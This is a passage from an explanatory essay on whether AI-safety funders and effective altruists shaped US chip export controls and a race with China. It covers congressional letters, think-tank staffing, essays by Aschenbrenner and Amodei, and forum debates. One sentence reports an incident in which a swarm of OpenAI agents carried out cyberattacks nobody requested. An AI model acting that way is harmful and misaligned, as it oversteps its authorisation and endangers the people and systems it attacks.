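The claim that effective altruists stoked hostility to China comes mainly from outlets other than Politico, whose 2023 investigation did not report it. Jacobin made the claim in 2023 and again in February 2024, and the Washington Examiner later looked into Horizon fellows and export controls.

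### Senator Cruz's letters

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, also drew on Politico's reporting in 2024, but his concern was that the Biden administration was regulating AI too heavily. On 1 July Cruz (2024) asked the Commerce Department to list everyone working there under the 1970 Act or a similar programme. He also sent requests to three other agencies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). He noted that agencies had met many deadlines under the executive order while hiring only 150 people into AI roles, and suspected that outsiders had done the work.

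Cruz added, citing the New York Post, that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Commerce. He concluded from this that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside. The closest thing to evidence of company involvement he offered was that two officials had previously worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In September Cruz (2024) wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in the executive order. He had a more substantial point here, because all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress appeared in the order. But he also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and devoted much of the letter to accusing RAND of helping the administration censor Americans.

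A third letter urged the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, particularly the British-based Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) presented the request as a defence against Europeans trying to hamstring American AI. Cruz's complaint was almost the reverse of Jacobin's, because he feared that these groups would hold the United States back.

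### The documents on Buchanan's hiring

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) connected chips to the 1970 Act. Records obtained through its freedom of information request showed that Matheny had hired Buchanan under the Act to help with AI policy. Buchanan was then running CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Although CSET depended on Open Philanthropy, taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. His case is quite different from that of a fellow whose salary came from Horizon.

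The Examiner nevertheless suggested a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time that Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Buchanan helped to restrict chip exports, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions. But Buchanan had told senators in 2019, before Anthropic existed, that export controls might work on AI hardware, so he did not get the idea from the company's interests. The Examiner acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean donors had dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

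Buchanan replied that he had strictly followed the law and the ethics rules, and that only Biden and his senior aides had directed his work. He added that President Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts. In 2025, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The transfer reduced his personal financial interest in the company, but it came years after the decisions in dispute.

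The Examiner made one misleading statement about the policy, that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". In May 2025 the administration moved to repeal a later rule, known as the diffusion rule, which would have regulated sales of advanced chips to every country. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained, the rule put China in a group of countries already barred from buying such chips. Dropping it did not lift the earlier ban, and most of Biden's controls on China stayed in place.

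The administration did weaken the ban with its deals for Nvidia and AMD. Some officials told The Wire China that these deals came about because the administration had gutted the National Security Council and lost much of its technical expertise, not because it had deliberately changed strategy. One former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". If they are right, policy depends a good deal on who holds these jobs.

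### Horizon fellows and export controls

Horizon fellows almost certainly did not bring about the October 2022 controls, because the foundation funded their first cohort in 2022 and Biden had approved the plan by early that year. They could have helped to defend or extend the controls afterwards, and the Washington Examiner found some who worked on export controls. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions work "supporting export controls". Another fellow, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, studied how the controls might reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government.

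The Examiner also pointed to Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters questioning Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Even if the fellow had, Banks may have wanted someone with technical knowledge to carry out a policy he already favoured.

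Horizon says that host offices decide what fellows work on. It had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and a source close to the institute told the Examiner that they held a wide range of views on export controls. This makes a coordinated campaign less likely, though individual fellows could still have an effect.

Matheny provided a stronger link when he told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that the organization's analyses had "informed new export controls" as well as a forthcoming White House action. He was presumably referring to that month's update of the 2022 rules. The quotation may come from a recording of a RAND meeting that Politico obtained. If so, Politico's reporting did mention export controls, at least in passing. The remark is good evidence that a think tank with Open Philanthropy funding contributed to later controls, although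 Matheny was a chief executive describing his organization's importance to its own staff.

The placements show that people with a similar outlook, several of whom had worked together at CSET, gained regular access to the offices that made AI policy. They do not show that the foundation wanted the chip controls, or that RAND would have given different advice without the foundation's money. To show that the foundation directed their work, critics would need evidence such as a grant condition, a message asking for a particular policy, or draft text that the foundation had passed to a fellow. Nobody has published such evidence about chips. Its absence is somewhat less reassuring because records on borrowed officials and congressional fellows are poor, but poor records are not evidence that the foundation gave directions.

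## Whether AI safety advocates promoted a race with China

Fellows and seconded officials mostly work out of public view, so critics have had to guess their views on China. But two 2024 essays by people with roots in the AI safety community openly argued that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI.

### The two essays

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He had worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre of longtermist research, and helped run the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He later started an investment firm focused on AI.

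In his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States "must win" the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), because whoever built it first would dominate everyone else militarily. He compared a lead of one to three years with the technological advantage that let an American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in 100 hours in 1991. He thought China could still catch up, because it could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories.

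Aschenbrenner also argued for winning the race on safety grounds. He thought a two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months at a dangerous point, while a lead of only two months would leave no room for caution. He called an international safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of it too easily. He wanted democracies to get well ahead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else.

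Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had worked on the risks of AI since 2016. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was mostly about AI's benefits, but it also proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly and deny its rivals chips and chipmaking equipment. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes a passage in which the coalition would seek "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer AI's benefits (the carrot) to countries that supported its plan to promote democracy.

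Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagreed about chips. Aschenbrenner thought China's existing chip factories were good enough, so he relied mainly on American construction and better security. Amodei put more weight on holding China back.

Others in the community objected to both essays. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, warned that Aschenbrenner's account of national security would make the dangerous world he described more likely. But Tegmark observed that the entente strategy was gaining support in AI safety circles as well as in national security and technology circles.

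Anthropic later lobbied for chip controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that the company backed stronger controls in March 2025, unlike Microsoft and Nvidia. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) asked Congress to strengthen controls on computing hardware and restrict exports of certain models. In December, Chhabra (2025), who had helped design the 2022 controls and now spoke for Anthropic, told senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

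### The commission's Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The 793-page report contained no evidence for this, and mentioned AGI only where it recommended that the United States pursue it. The report also referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", though no product of that name has existed.

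The recommendation resembles Aschenbrenner's argument, and his essay had reached people close to power, including Ivanka Trump, who had shared it online. But there is no public evidence that the commission relied on it. A forum user who searched the report did not find Aschenbrenner's name. Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, looked through the list of witnesses and found only two from an organization close to EA, CSET. On a quick reading, neither clearly called for a race. Amodei's essay came out only about a month before the report, probably too late to have shaped it. By contrast, Transformer describes Helberg as an adviser to the head of Palantir, a defence software company that had long argued for more military spending on AI to counter China.

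### The dispute on the EA Forum

The report upset many effective altruists, who argued about it in *Ben_West's Quick takes*, a running thread Ben West started in 2021. West admitted that he used to think it silly to worry that discussing AI's power would set off an arms race, because defence leaders would never listen to "random internet charity nerds", but he now thought they were listening.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that Aschenbrenner's essay alone might have done enough harm to make EA's total impact negative. He said this was because EA is good at finding places where one person can have enormous influence, but has no reliable way to work out what to do there or to get people of good character into them.

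Dickens thought the commission had either ignored effective altruists or listened only to the parts it liked. In his experience, the overwhelming majority of people working on AI safety thought arms races were bad and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) was the main danger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the related forum LessWrong, was less sure. He had heard that much of the policy world around Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, and that several of its leaders "basically agreed with the China part" of Aschenbrenner's essay. He stressed that this was mostly rumour and gave it about a 50% chance of being true. He asked Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and Jason Matheny to make their views clear. He was more confident, at about 80%, that Amodei had long used the need to beat China to justify Anthropic's work on more powerful models.

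Amodei confirmed part of this in early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that he had believed "for a long time" that keeping the United States ahead was very important, and that he was now talking about it for the first time. Open Philanthropy's later statement that democracies should keep their advantage in AI also fits what Habryka had heard. But Habryka himself pointed out that someone can hold that view without wanting a Manhattan Project.

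A pseudonymous user, Dicentra, remembered CSET very differently, as an organization known for restraint. Dicentra said it had shown that China's AI was less advanced than Washington feared. Dicentra conceded that CSET's work on export controls was more ambiguous, but said some of those involved liked that the controls set China back without directly advancing American AI. Habryka thought the controls were a central example of hawkishness, though he praised Helen Toner's efforts to calm fears of China.

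Another user, AGB, recalled that "we need to beat China" was a much more common view among effective altruists before ChatGPT. West did not remember it that way. If AGB was right, some of the policy staff may have kept a view that others later dropped. Habryka suspected that being in Washington had changed them, because people there are at a disadvantage if they believe that AI will be extremely powerful but deny any urgency about China.

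Dickens and Habryka then identified a disagreement about values. Dickens thought a race was wrong even if there was only a 5% chance that AI would be hard to align. Habryka answered that many of the hawks considered an AI with "China's values" about as bad as a catastrophe, a view he did not share. People who agree about the technical risks can therefore disagree about whether to race, depending on how bad they think Chinese rule would be. For example, a race might make a Chinese victory ten percentage points less likely and a fatal loss of control five points more likely. Racing would then be worthwhile if the two outcomes were equally bad, but not if a Chinese victory were only a quarter as bad.

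### Controls as a brake

The safety case for chip controls depends on four claims:

1. Developers take more risks when a rival is close behind.
2. Controls keep the rival further behind.
3. They do so without making American developers go faster.
4. The leaders will use the extra time to make their systems safer.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were about even in AI, both would keep pushing ahead. If the United States had a two-year lead, it could perhaps spend six months of it on safety. It could gain that lead by accelerating or by holding China back, and he preferred to rely on export controls because acceleration leaves less time to be careful. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

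Most people on both sides accept that close races are dangerous, but the critics question whether China is in one with America. Transformer found no mention of AGI in China's main AI plan and no effort by Beijing to concentrate computing power to build it, though Chinese companies such as DeepSeek say they want to reach AGI. If American companies are mainly racing one another, chip controls will not slow them down. Amodei answered that a law could bind all the American companies at once. But he also said that the usual objection to such laws, that China would overtake a more cautious America, was "absolutely correct".

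Advocates of controls have often asked for acceleration as well. Aschenbrenner wanted a huge programme to build data centres and power stations. Amodei told ChinaTalk that "some amount of acceleration" would be necessary. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) called for tighter controls and for democracies to adopt AI faster. In it, Anthropic disliked the word "race" because it implies a finish line, but still wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months.

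For a long time there was also little sign that anyone would use the lead to improve safety. This changed somewhat in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) said that AI companies must slow down. Amodei was alarmed by AI's growing role in building its successors, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access, whatever its competitors did. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed legal speed limits and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. Amodei still wanted to maintain export controls.

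In May Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month pause might erase most or all of that lead. By Amodei's own logic, that is a good reason to tighten the controls before slowing down. The case for caution at home has therefore become a case for putting more pressure on China.

### How Beijing responded

Critics say this kind of pressure signals hostility, and Beijing did take Amodei's September essay that way. In it, Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei was trying to slow China down while admitting he would eventually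 need its cooperation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report reprinted by People's Daily Online, also accused him of protecting his business. Chinese state media would probably attack any American plan to restrict chips, but Xiang's objection is still reasonable.

It is harder to show that the controls have prevented agreements. In September 2026, with controls in force, the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI and a line for reporting safety incidents. In mid-November, MacCarthy (2026) expected the talks to survive even a new round of restrictions (*Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*). The controls might still make it harder to reach a treaty limiting AI, which would go much further than a dialogue. Talk of winning may also do damage, separately from the controls. Transformer reported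 that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the Trump administration's stated aim of "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

### Whether the controls hold China back

Jacob Davis, who wrote the Jacobin articles, thought DeepSeek had settled this. In *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025), he argued that the company's R1 model had rivalled American ones with about a tenth of the computing power. He thought the controls had pushed Chinese researchers towards more efficient algorithms, so CSET's alumni had "bet on the wrong horse". He called this explanation of DeepSeek's efficiency a "broad suspicion", and the evidence did not support a much stronger claim.

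DeepSeek still used American chips, however. Amodei told ChinaTalk that it probably had about 50,000 of them, citing an estimate from SemiAnalysis. Some were H100s that someone must have smuggled or bought through a front. Others were H800s, a version that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell until the government closed the loophole in 2023. R1 is therefore better evidence that the early controls leaked than that computing power doesn't matter. Efficient algorithms are also more useful to a company with more chips to run them on.

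By 2026 China's shortage of chips was plain. Anthropic cited an analysis which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in the controls, but Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study from December 2026, also found a large gap. Rhodium estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies:

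| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip industry struggles | 2030, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent American computing power through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stop smuggling and uncontrolled rentals, and withdraw licences for Nvidia's H200 chip | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The strict policy gives the United States a bigger lead in every column, but critics say that controls cause China's chip industry to succeed. If the industry succeeded under strict controls but failed without them, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the controls would have gained the United States only a few years.

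It is uncertain whether controls make that difference. MacCarthy thinks they only help Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. He also thinks Chinese leaders would rather accept worse chips for a time than depend on the United States permanently, in which case relaxing the controls would not stop the drive either. Anthropic points out that China's big chip programmes began before the controls. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but thought this almost irrelevant because the critical period would be over by 2030. The controls look useful to someone who expects powerful AI that soon, but on a longer view they look more likely to give the United States a temporary advantage and leave it with a stronger competitor.

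### Who sold the race

Transformer, a publication about AI, argued in 2026 that technology companies had done most to persuade Washington that it was in a race with China. It dates American fears of losing to 2017, two years before CSET opened. That year Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulation could let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military, also used the threat of losing to China to argue for defence spending.

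The companies kept using the argument against safety rules. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan, and used it to support every proposal.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has an obvious interest in technology companies being blamed. Still, most of the examples are public statements that anyone can check, and the article also examines the funder's own circle. It names CSET, RAND and Open Philanthropy among those who seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and discusses both Amodei and Aschenbrenner. It also shows that technology companies and AI safety advocates are hard to separate, since Anthropic belongs to both groups.

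The companies' campaign is based on the claim that AI safety advocates would help China win, which is the opposite of Jacobin's charge. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on blogger Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten, replies that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear which side they would help. Severe enough limits on American developers alone could help China, as Amodei has said. The cruder accusation that effective altruists want China to win does not fit their record on chips. Throughout 2025 and 2026, Anthropic asked for restrictions on China that Nvidia opposed.

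### After the Nvidia scandal

In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The reports described her as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Trump's advisers David Sacks and Elon Musk doubted that allegation, and Sacks portrayed Huang's resignation as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies, according to Rhodium Group. AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) suggested that Huang might return.

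The scandal strengthened support for tighter controls among politicians with no known connection to EA. MacCarthy reported that the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appeared to favour the controls. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require companies to track their chips, and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, wanted a "complete ban" on advanced chips. Some of the old group were still involved, including Chris McGuire, who wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy.

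The Commerce Department then issued a rule against such rentals in overseas data centres. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Rhodium Group, which called it the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. Rhodium thought Trump would most likely waver between strict controls and deals with Beijing, while China went on building its own chip industry. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei said in December he would support a pause in frontier AI development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.
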